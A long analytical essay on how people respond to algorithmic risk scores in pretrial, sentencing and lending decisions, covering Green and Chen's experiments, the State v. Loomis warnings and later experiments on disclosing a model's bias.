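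Having participants predict before they saw the score cut the influence gap from 0.38 to 0.07 and the deviation gap from 2.3 to 0.6 points. The two influence gaps are not strictly comparable. In the predict-first condition, Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own initial answer, while in the other conditions they measured it from the average answer of people who never saw the score. Suppose this average is 30% for a defendant and the score is 40%. If a participant ignores the score and predicts 50%, the score's measured influence in the plain-score condition is (50 − 30)/(40 − 30) = 2. In the predict-first condition, the measured influence on the same person is 0, and the case counts as one where the score was lower than the prediction.

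Measuring from the initial answer also leaves out anything people had learned from earlier scores. If that learning raised predictions more for Black defendants, the influence gap would not show it. The deviation gap avoids both problems because it compares the final answer with the score in every condition. It is therefore the better evidence that predicting first reduced the disparity. The remaining gap of 0.6 points could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

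None of the other conditions did as well. Feedback produced the widest deviation gap, at 4.1 points, and an influence gap as large as the plain score's. The explanations did not eliminate the deviation gap, so if double-counting was the cause, telling people which features the score already included was not enough to stop it.

Noti and Chen did not replicate the deviation gap, but they reran only the condition in which it had nearly vanished in 2019, so their result is weak evidence about people who see the plain score. Their influence gap of 0.08 is almost the same as the 0.07 from 2019.

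When they counted any prediction above 30% as "high risk", predicting first and then seeing the score lowered the overall false positive rate from 53% to 38%. But the racial gap in errors, which combined false positives and false negatives, was 0.152, compared with 0.094 for people with no advice. The algorithm itself had the widest gap. People who respond more evenly to a calibrated score can still take on its unequal error rates.

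### A critique of human review, or an argument for better design?

Green and Chen concluded that, under every design they tried, people lacked the abilities that human review requires. Their data also support a more hopeful reading. Asking people for their own prediction before showing them the score requires little of a court, and it gave the best accuracy in both tasks and the smallest racial gaps. The wording of an algorithm's advice can matter too. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental-health crises. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, their choices remained unbiased.

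The hopeful reading is right about accuracy and probably about fairness, though the effects are modest. It has much less support on reliability, and most later tests of asking people to predict before they see the score have also found little improvement there.

Fogliato and colleagues had half of their participants predict before seeing the score, while the others saw it immediately. They found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed their data by comparing people with an ideal decision maker who had the same information. People do worse than this ideal when they follow the algorithm too often or too rarely overall, and when they follow it in the wrong cases. Predicting first reduced the loss from following it at the wrong rate, but the loss from following it in the wrong cases was slightly higher.

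Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Their participants judged defendants' guilt from witness testimony, with help from a fictitious AI system that contradicted the evidence in a third of the cases. In the first of two experiments, with 150 people, 66% of those who judged the misleading case before seeing the AI's assessment got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Once the people who judged first had also seen the assessment, only 43% of them gave the right final answer, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright. Most of those who ended up wrong chose "medium" on a three-step scale. In the second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the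 others got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's assessments.

Researchers call designs like this one "cognitive forcing", because they make people think before they can accept the advice. According to the review of earlier work in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing makes people follow wrong advice less often, but also right advice less often. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence risk, a task close to pretrial prediction, in which three forcing designs all failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (November 2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before seeing an AI's, but still calls it "an open behavioral question" whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first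 answer.

Agudo and colleagues suggested keeping the person's first judgment and having a third party settle any disagreement with the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a version of this on existing data, including the predictions that Fogliato's participants made before they saw the score. If the person and the algorithm agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, a second person's independent judgment decided. In every dataset examined, this was more accurate than letting the first person revise their judgment after seeing the advice. The method doesn't require anyone to recognise when the algorithm is wrong, but a court using it would need a second judge whenever the first judge and the score disagreed.

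## The 2021 experiment: from predicting risk to deciding on detention and loans

Participants in the 2019 experiments only predicted what defendants would do, but a judge also has to decide what to do about it. A 40% chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested is a factual estimate that court records can later support or undermine. To decide whether 40% is enough to justify jail, the judge must also weigh the harm of jail, which takes away the defendant's liberty, can make them lose their job and makes it harder to prepare a defence. Government lending involves a similar balance, because a programme set up to help the poorest applicants has reason to accept more defaults than a lender who cares only about repayment and will turn them away.

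McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, separate the two steps with a formula. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have complied, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to break the terms of release. Jail is then the better choice when the risk is above

*p** = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If jailing someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who commits a violation, the threshold for detention is 50%. A judge who thinks a needless jailing is three times as bad should detain only when the risk is above 75%. Two judges can therefore agree that a defendant's risk is 60% and still decide differently, without either being wrong about the facts.

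Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves a decision-maker's estimate of risk without changing the threshold for acting on it. Green and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

### Why they needed separate groups

Suppose a judge jails a defendant after seeing a score but would have released him without it. The judge may now think the defendant is more dangerous, or may think him as dangerous as before but worry more about danger. Both changes lead to the same decision, so Green and Chen thought that two earlier simulations of sentencing, one with 83 law students and one with 340 judges, could not show which had occurred, since they compared only decisions made with and without a score.

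To tell the two explanations apart, Green and Chen needed to know how risky each decision-maker thought the defendant was. But asking decision-makers for a number would make them think about risk even if they had seen no score, which would hide the effect the researchers were looking for. Green and Chen therefore had some participants predict risk and others make decisions, and used the predictions to estimate what the decision-makers believed.

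The experiment recruited participants on Mechanical Turk in May 2020, and 2,140 passed the comprehension and attention checks, with 1,040 working on pretrial release and 1,100 on government home-improvement loans. Half of the participants in each setting saw a risk score. Within each half, three quarters made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people (detain or release, reject or approve), and the rest predicted the risk for 40 people on a scale from 0% to 100%. All cases came from the same pools of 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants. The tutorial described the competing aims in each setting, including those unrelated to risk.

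The pretrial score used the same data and five features as in 2019. For loans, Green and Chen trained a model on 45,218 home-improvement loans from Lending Club, using seven facts about the applicant and the loan. They knew of no government that used risk scores for such loans, but chose the setting because it resembles other decisions about public benefits. The score was a percentage and came with no recommendation.

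### What participants predicted and decided

The risk score improved predictions in both settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average prediction quality rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. The risk score also lowered people's average estimates of risk, slightly for defendants (from 40.6% to 38.9%) and much more for loan applicants (from 38.5% to 24.3%).

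Decisions did not always change in line with risk estimates. The detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, roughly what one would expect from slightly lower estimates. The loan rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, even though people who saw the score thought applicants were much less likely to default.

To compare people who perceived the same risk, Green and Chen fitted a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome:

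log-odds of detention or rejection = *a* + *b* × risk + *c* × shown + *d* × (risk × shown)

Here "risk" is the average prediction that other participants made about the same person, in units of ten percentage points. For deciders who saw the score, the average uses predictions made with the score, and for deciders who did not, it uses predictions made without it. "Shown" is 1 if the decider saw the score and 0 otherwise. The model also allowed for some participants being harsher than others, some cases looking worse than others, and decisions drifting over the session.

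If the score changed only people's estimates, *c* and *d* would both be zero, because the same perceived risk would lead to the same decision with or without the score. A positive *c* with *d* at zero would mean people who saw the score were harsher at every level of perceived risk. A positive *d* would mean their decisions were more sensitive to perceived risk.

| | Detention | Loan rejection |
|---|---|---|
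| *a* (starting point) | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| *b* (effect of ten more points of risk) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *c* (change in starting point when the score is shown) | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| *d* (change in the effect of risk when the score is shown) | +0.27 | +0.05 (not significant) |

For a defendant with a perceived risk of 60%, the log-odds of detention without the score are −2.74 + 0.60 × 6 = 0.86, which is a 70% chance. With the score they are −3.88 + 0.87 × 6 = 1.34, or 79%. The two chances are equal at a perceived risk of about 42%. People who saw the score were more lenient below that level and harsher above it. For loans, they were harsher at every level of perceived risk, and the odds of rejection roughly doubled.

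| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown | Rejection, no score | Rejection, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Green and Chen conclude that the score made participants more sensitive to risk in the pretrial setting and more averse to it in the loans setting. They do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already have been considering risk when judging defendants, so the score only amplified this, whereas for loans it introduced a new concern.

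### Where the 1.9% and the 8.3% come from

The paper's two best-known figures are that the score increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points. Both come from simulations, because Green and Chen wanted to compare what happened with what would have happened if the score had improved people's estimates and changed nothing else. No participants in the experiment were in that situation.

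Green and Chen modeled how participants predicted risk and how they made decisions, fitting each model separately for people who saw the score and people who did not. They then applied the models to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants who were not part of the experiment. For the imaginary world, in which the score changed only predictions, they combined the predictions of people who saw the score with the decision rule of people who did not. For the real world, they used both the predictions and the decision rule of people who saw the score.

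In the pretrial simulation, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 percentage points in the imaginary world and 7.5 in the real one, about a third larger. The change in decision-making reduced detention for both groups, but the gap widened because the rate fell more for white defendants (4.9 points) than for Black defendants (3.0 points). The share of people who were detained but would not have broken the terms of release also fell.

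For loans, the simulated rejection rate was 22.2% without the score, 14.9% if the score had changed only estimates, and 23.2% with its full effect. The 8.3-point "reduction in aid" is the difference between the last two figures. Approvals were 76.8% with the full effect instead of 85.1%, about a tenth lower, and rejections were more than half again as high. But the rejection rate was only one point higher than with no score at all, so most of the "reduction in aid" is extra lending that better predictions could have brought but did not.

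The simulations make the results look more certain than they are. Green and Chen ran 1,000 trials and report p-values below 0.001, but each trial only redraws decisions at random from the same modeled probabilities, so running more would lower the p-values without adding evidence about people. The size of the racial gap in the experiment itself is also uncertain. Green and Chen report that it rose from 8.8 points without the score to 10.4 with it, but the average rates they give for each race imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. They may have averaged over decisions in one case and over defendants in the other.

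It is also unclear how much of the 1.9 points comes from greater sensitivity to risk. The simulation's decision model was more detailed than the regression above, and it let the score change how people responded to a defendant's race, age, offence and record as well as to perceived risk. The steeper slope in the regression does widen the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants. Participants with the score estimated the average risk at 40.7% for Black defendants and 35.7% for white defendants. In the regression, those two risks lead to detention rates about 7 points apart under the decision rule of people without the score, and about 10 points apart under the rule of people with it.

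### Did people's priorities change?

The argument depends on treating other people's average prediction as the decider's own belief. Green and Chen defend this as a reasonable proxy, with each average based on about 18 predictions. But an average doesn't show how widely people disagree, and a score may well make them disagree less by giving them a common number to settle on. In the first 2019 experiment, participants who saw the score gave exactly that number in about 41% of their predictions.

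If estimates do become more alike, the slope can steepen while everyone's priorities stay the same. Green and Chen do not discuss this possibility, and the following illustration is not theirs. Suppose every decider, with or without the score, detains a defendant whose risk they estimate at above 42%. Suppose also that estimates of any one defendant's risk form a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 26 points without the score and 18 points with it.

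| Average estimate | Illustration, no score | Illustration, score shown | Fitted by Green and Chen, no score | Fitted by Green and Chen, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 76% | 84% | 70% | 79% |

When the average estimate is 60%, more people detain with the score because fewer of them have a private estimate below 42%. When it is 30%, fewer people detain because fewer have an estimate above 42%. These changes are close to the ones in the experiment, although nobody in the illustration cares more about risk than before. The spreads of 26 and 18 are invented, so the table shows only that the explanation could work. Their average, 22, is about the spread that Green and Chen report for all predictions together. The obvious test would be to compare the spread for people who saw the score with the spread for people who did not, but Green and Chen do not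 report these separately.

Statisticians call this Berkson error. It arises when researchers use a group's average in place of each member's own value. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, encountered it in a brain cancer study in which researchers knew the typical exposure to electromagnetic fields in an occupation but not each worker's own exposure. They note that Berkson error does not bias a linear regression but can bias a nonlinear one. Green and Chen used logistic regression, which is nonlinear.

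The closest alternative that Green and Chen do consider is that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reply that participants who saw the score did not report more confidence, and that confidence could not explain the loans result. They also argue that if confidence did make people rely more on perceived risk, the effect would be equivalent to making risk more salient. This last argument does not address the point about spread, because in the illustration each person relies on their own estimate as much as before.

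The exit survey gives slight evidence that participants' priorities did not change. Participants divided 100 points among the aims that a judge or loan officer should pursue. Those who had seen the score gave 29.9 points to keeping dangerous people off the streets, and those who had not gave 30.9, a difference that chance could explain. In the loans setting, the two groups also gave similar weight to repayment. In both settings, people who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen take this as a sign that participants did not notice how the score had changed them, but one would also expect these answers if their values had not changed.

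This would weaken the claim that the score had quietly changed how people weigh liberty against safety, but it would not remove the racial disparity. If people agree more closely about risk, and their shared estimates are higher for Black defendants, the gap in detention will still grow.

### The loans result

A narrower spread of estimates cannot explain the loans result. It should have reduced rejections among applicants with low perceived risk, but the regression shows an increase at every level of perceived risk. For loans, it is unclear whether deciders lowered their estimates as much as predictors did.

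People who predicted default without the score put the average risk at 38.5%, but only 15.3% of the 300 applicants defaulted. Showing predictors the score lowered their average estimate by 14 points. If deciders had ignored the score, they would still have rejected about 22% of applicants, but the regression would have assigned those applicants a risk 14 points lower. The deciders would therefore have appeared much more risk-averse even though their behavior had not changed.

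Green and Chen answer that this is implausible. The score lowered the average estimate for 92.3% of applicants, yet almost half of those applicants faced a higher rejection rate when deciders saw it. They argue that the objection would require the score to have lowered predictors' estimates and raised deciders' estimates of the same people. But even if the score had no effect on deciders, about half of the applicants would have had a higher rejection rate with it. Only about 40 people decided on each applicant with the score and about 40 without it, so the two rejection rates could easily differ by several points by chance.

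Another result is better evidence that deciders used the score. Across applicants, a ten-point larger fall in the average estimate went with a rejection rate about four points lower. So deciders probably learned something from the score, though perhaps only which applicants were safer than others. A person asked for a number may say 38% about someone who looks fairly safe, then learn from the score that 24% is a more sensible number for the same impression. Deciders who never name a number have no such error to correct, so the score may change their decisions less. The results fit both this explanation and greater aversion to risk.

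### Other reasons a score might change decisions

Even if the score did change people's preferences, they may not have become more concerned about risk. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people weigh a mistake more heavily when they made it against the algorithm's advice, either because others will blame them or because they feel the loss more keenly. A judge who considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad would detain defendants whose risk is above 50%. If a bad outcome counts double when the judge released someone against advice to detain, that threshold falls to 33%. If a needless jailing counts double when the judge detained someone against advice to release, it rises to 67%. The judge becomes harsher when advised to detain and more lenient when advised to release, which resembles the pretrial result.

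Green and Chen showed participants a score without advice, but McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people can read a high score as a recommendation. Recommendations can affect decisions on their own. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions after the state added recommendations to unchanged risk predictions. The online participants in the 2021 experiment had nobody to blame them, so the feeling of loss is a more likely motive there than avoiding blame.

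Lurie and Mulligan, in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, object to the growing use of online workers as stand-ins for judges in this kind of research. Green and Chen present such experiments as a cheap early test to run before trials with professionals and before any agency adopts a tool.

The experiment's pay scheme is also a problem, because predictors could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy while deciders got a flat $3. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers cannot call participants' decisions flawed unless they told the participants how they would judge those decisions. Otherwise, each participant has to guess how bad a needless jailing is compared with a missed court date, and different guesses are equally legitimate. The three researchers reviewed 39 studies that drew conclusions about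 flaws in AI-assisted decisions and found that only ten had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can still show that a tool changed decisions, and the 2021 experiment does show this for detention. It is harder to say whether the change was for the worse. Green and Chen report that the score made detention decisions more "accurate" and loan decisions less so. They put the word in quotation marks because a judge who releases a risky defendant to protect the defendant's liberty has not made a wrong prediction.

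## The warning to judges required by State v. Loomis

The volunteers in Green and Chen's experiments saw a risk score without any warning about its faults. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has required such a warning for judges since July 2016, when it decided Eric Loomis's appeal. Judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, but the report that contains it must also include a written list of the score's weaknesses. One item on the list concerns race, and it has become the best-known official bias disclosure to a decision-maker.

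### How the score entered Loomis's sentence

In early 2013, prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", which allows a judge to take them into account at sentencing.

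A corrections officer then wrote a presentence report, the background document that a judge reads before sentencing, and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment rated Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten, and he scored high on all three. The report also included an instruction from the Department of Corrections that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the scores in sentencing Loomis.

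The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, and called him "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision. When Loomis asked for a new hearing, a defence expert testified that Northpointe had not designed COMPAS for decisions about prison, and that courts did not know whether it compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

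### What the court allowed

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the opinion upholding the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis's lawyers had argued that the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because Northpointe kept the formula secret. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any of the answers. Loomis also argued that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group, while he had a right to an individual sentence. Bradley agreed about COMPAS but held that the sentence was still individual as long as the score did not decide it. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. Bradley held that this made the scores more accurate and that Loomis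 had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Loomis made no separate claim about race, which Bradley discussed only as a question of accuracy.

The court let judges consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community, and judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it.

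These limits are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but if the answer is no, the offender usually goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that the opinion was one of the most sophisticated any court had written on risk tools. He also expected a high score to still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal.

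### The five cautions

Besides these limits, the presentence report must contain five cautions:

- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary and has not disclosed how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores "disproportionately classify minority offenders as having a higher risk of recidivism".
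- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected the cautions to help judges assess how accurate a score was and avoid giving it too much weight. She also expected judges to depart from a score that did not fit the defendant. She noted that the Department of Corrections predicted its own staff would disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The court wanted the cautions to change as research came in, so that the one about the national sample, for example, would be removed or replaced after a validation study in Wisconsin.

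### Why the caution about race is hard to use

The caution contains no figures to tell a judge which way to adjust a score, by how much, or for which defendants.

Even the direction of the bias is unclear from the warning. Bradley cited ProPublica's finding about false positives and other studies in which COMPAS predicted reoffending less well for Black offenders. She also cited a concern that risk tools count factors outside a person's control, such as family background. The warning's phrase "disproportionately classify" could refer to several faults, and each calls for a different response.

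| If the fault is that… | A Black defendant's high score | A Black defendant's low score |
|---|---|---|
| scores overstate Black defendants' risk | lower the estimate | lower the estimate |
| scores are less accurate for Black defendants, but not too high on average | lower the estimate | raise the estimate |
| false positive rates differ, but the scores are calibrated | leave it alone | leave it alone |

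The size of the bias matters as much as its direction. Suppose that 60% of white defendants with a certain score reoffend, but only 50% of Black defendants with the same score. A judge who knew this would take 10 points off a Black defendant's estimate. A judge who knew only that studies had "raised questions" might take off nothing, leaving the estimate 10 points too high, or might take off 30 points, making it 20 points too low.

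The court had no such figures to give. Wisconsin had not done a validation study, and Northpointe disputed ProPublica's figures, which came from Florida. Bradley wrote in a footnote that the court was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the research she cited. That probably explains the warning's mild wording.

The caution is also unclear about which defendants it covers. It refers to "minority offenders", while ProPublica compared Black and white defendants, so a judge sentencing a Hispanic or Native American defendant cannot tell whether the evidence applies.

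The warning also raises a legal problem because, as Roggensack noted, due process forbids judges to use race or gender as a reason for a sentence. A judge who lowers a score because the defendant is Black has arguably let race affect the sentence, but if the judge leaves the score alone, the warning has had no effect. The court did not explain how to resolve this.

### Objections to the notice

The fullest early criticism was an unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017). The comment argued that telling judges to be sceptical does not tell them how sceptical to be, so they might discount the scores too little, or so much that they overlook low-risk offenders. It also argued that judges cannot adjust for the faults of a tool whose workings are secret, and would have preferred courts to exclude secret tools or restrict their use until more studies were available.

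The secrecy of COMPAS's formula matters less for racial bias than it first appears. ProPublica measured the tool's error rates without the formula, using only the scores and what the defendants did afterwards. A judge who wanted to correct for racial bias would need the same kind of data from Wisconsin, which publishing the formula would not provide.

Secrecy causes more trouble with double-counting, which Green and Chen suspected in their first experiment. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Loomis's judge had already read his. The judge concluded from the record that Loomis would probably do badly under supervision, then said that the high score reinforced this. But a score based mainly on someone's record will usually match what a judge concludes from the same record. The rule that other factors must independently support the sentence does not solve this, since criminal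 history is one of those factors. None of the five cautions mentions the overlap.

Critics also doubted that a warning could undo the effect of seeing a risk score. The *Harvard Law Review* author cited anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever figure one starts from. Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected on the day of the ruling in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Northpointe's method was a black box protected by trade secrecy. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016) quotes her warning that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights.

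Green and Chen did not test a warning, but an argument in their second 2019 paper applies to the ruling. They wrote that institutions praise the information an algorithm provides while cautioning that it should not determine the decision. Officials must then work out when to override the algorithm. The participants in Green and Chen's study could not tell when the score was accurate, though judges might do better than those volunteers. People in that position may also feel less responsible for the result.

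The argument is strongest against Bradley's request that judges spot the individual cases where a score does not fit. It would be weaker against a notice that gave the size of a score's bias. If Wisconsin had established that a score overstated one group's risk by ten points, a judge could subtract ten points without being able to recognise any particular mistake.

### The case for the notice

Bradley's defence compares scores with the habit or intuition that corrections officers and judges had often used to settle questions about treatment and supervision. She quoted an earlier Wisconsin ruling against trusting conclusions "that seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". On her account, a score with a notice adds information and leaves the judge to weigh it. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, Wisconsin's *Brief in Opposition* (Schimel and Tseytlin, 2017) likewise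 described a judge who considers a score without basing the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the appeal that June.

The notice also preserves the defendant's right to contest the score, which may be its most practical benefit. A defence lawyer who reads that studies have questioned COMPAS can find those studies, or call an expert as Loomis did, and argue about how far the studies apply to the client. The lawyer may be better placed than the judge to use the caution, but the benefit depends heavily on how much time and money the defence has. The *Harvard Law Review* author noted that most defendants plead guilty, so the presentence report supplies most of what the judge knows about them.

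The duty to explain a sentence is a weaker protection than it looks because of how the court applied it to Loomis. The judge had not seen the five cautions when sentencing him, but the court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge later said it would have been the same without the score. Any judge could say that, perhaps sincerely, and an appeal court could hardly check it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the opinion, wanted a stricter rule requiring judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant, so that an appeal court could see how they had responded to the warnings. She reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject, though in her view it "needed all the help it could get". Trial judges,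 who have less time and fewer briefs, are unlikely to understand the tool better.

### Iowa and California

Other states did not simply copy the Wisconsin notice. In Iowa, Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary, and the prosecutor recommended probation. The presentence report included a result from a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated intensive supervision, and the judge sent Guise to prison. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Guise* in 2018. It did not decide whether due process requires a warning, because Guise had not raised that argument with the sentencing judge.

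California's guidance for judges is a standard in the state's current rules, California Courts' *Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), which grew out of a 2017 proposal, the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure*. The first purpose it lists for risk assessments is to prevent biases in sentencing, whereas the Wisconsin caution treats the tool as a possible source of bias. The standard also advises judges to consider limitations that the probation report or a lawyer has raised, including research on whether the tool classifies people unfairly by race. This advice depends on someone raising the limitations, while the Wisconsin caution appears in every report that includes a COMPAS score.

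### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings directly in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

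The results were much the same when the researchers rewrote the warnings in plain language and told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were. Participants followed the advice significantly less only when they received feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings together. Even then, as critics of human review would predict, they departed from the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

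A lower risk estimate changes a decision only if it falls below the decision-maker's threshold for refusing bail, so warnings might change borderline decisions even if they have no detectable effect on average.

The experiment was about bail rather than sentencing, and its participants had no defence lawyer arguing about the score. They also received several warnings, so the result does not isolate the effect of the warning about race. Later experiments on lending and parole come closer to isolating it. Nobody appears to have tested the Wisconsin notice on sitting judges.

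## Telling people that a model is biased: a lending experiment and a parole experiment

A judge who reads the Wisconsin notice learns that COMPAS may misjudge minority offenders, but not by how much. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a more precise warning. Their participants judged loan applicants with help from an AI model, and halfway through they learned that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women. On its own, this information made no statistically significant difference to their decisions or to how fair they thought the model was.

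### A loan model that favours men

The loans came from Prosper, an American website for small personal loans. US law does not let lenders consider gender, so the records left it out and Goyal and colleagues invented it. They assigned a gender to each of about 14,000 borrowers so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, to imitate records shaped by past discrimination. They then trained two kinds of model. One used gender directly. The other could discriminate only through a proxy, the borrower's university, which was also invented and was sometimes a women's college.

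Goyal and colleagues had 350 online participants after excluding inattentive ones. Each participant judged ten loan profiles, filled in a survey, read the disclosure and judged ten more. A profile showed the model's prediction, the loan's size and purpose, and the borrower's occupation, employment status, home state and either gender or university. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "definitely late" to "definitely complete", and the researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model.

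Each set of ten contained five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so its approval rate for women was 67% of its rate for men, below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. The disclosure gave these figures and said that decision makers should follow the rule. In the college version, about half of the participants also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others read only that a model can discriminate through seemingly neutral features, for example by using postcodes as a proxy for race.

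Some participants also saw an explanation of every prediction, both before and after the disclosure. Each explanation was a row of bars showing how far each feature had pushed the model towards "complete" or "late". In the gender version, participants could see that being a woman counted against the applicant. The three groups without explanations had 45 to 51 people each, and the three with them had 68 or 69 each.

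### What changed after the disclosure

Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, dividing each participant's approval rate for women by their approval rate for men. A rise in this ratio means more equal treatment as long as it is below 1.

| Change in the ratio of women's to men's approval rates | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | −0.13* | −0.10* |
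| Bias disclosure, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Bias disclosure and college–gender link, no explanations | n/a | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Bias disclosure and college–gender link, with explanations | n/a | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Explanations, bias disclosure and link, compared with neither | n/a | +0.03 |

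An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

Explanations made decisions less equal before anyone had read a disclosure. They lowered approvals of women by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 when it used college, and barely changed approvals of men. In the gender version, the explanations made the bias obvious. People who saw them rated the model almost a full point less fair on a five-point scale, yet they followed its bias more closely than people who had not seen them. In the college version, the explanations did not change how fair people thought the model was.

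Disclosure without explanations had no significant effect on parity, accuracy, either kind of error or perceived fairness. When people were also told about the link between colleges and gender, they were more likely to call the model unfair and to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it, but their approvals did not become significantly more equal.

The disclosure raised parity significantly only for people who had explanations and a model that used colleges. The explanations had already reduced parity for these people by 0.10, and the disclosure mostly reversed that drop. Participants who had both explanations and disclosure ended up at about the level where participants with neither had begun.

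A participant who copied the model exactly would approve two women and three men. Changing one woman from "late" to "complete" would raise the ratio of women's to men's approvals from 0.67 to 1. The largest improvement in the experiment, a ten-point rise in women's approval rate, amounts to one more woman approved for every two participants.

### Knowing the bias but not the case

A participant who wanted to obey the four-fifths rule had to approve one more woman. However, the disclosure covered the direction and size of the bias but not the individual cases, and participants saw applicants one at a time, without knowing who was still to come. Goyal and colleagues point out that this made it difficult to choose the most deserving woman.

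Participants' written comments describe how they dealt with the model's bias. One approved a woman after remembering that the model had approved a man with the same job. Others resolved to ignore gender and then rejected a woman because of the remaining bars. Some of those who had seen the chart of colleges could not remember which ones admitted men, and many in that group who noticed the bias still gave a neutral answer or agreed with the model. One participant trusted the model regardless, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

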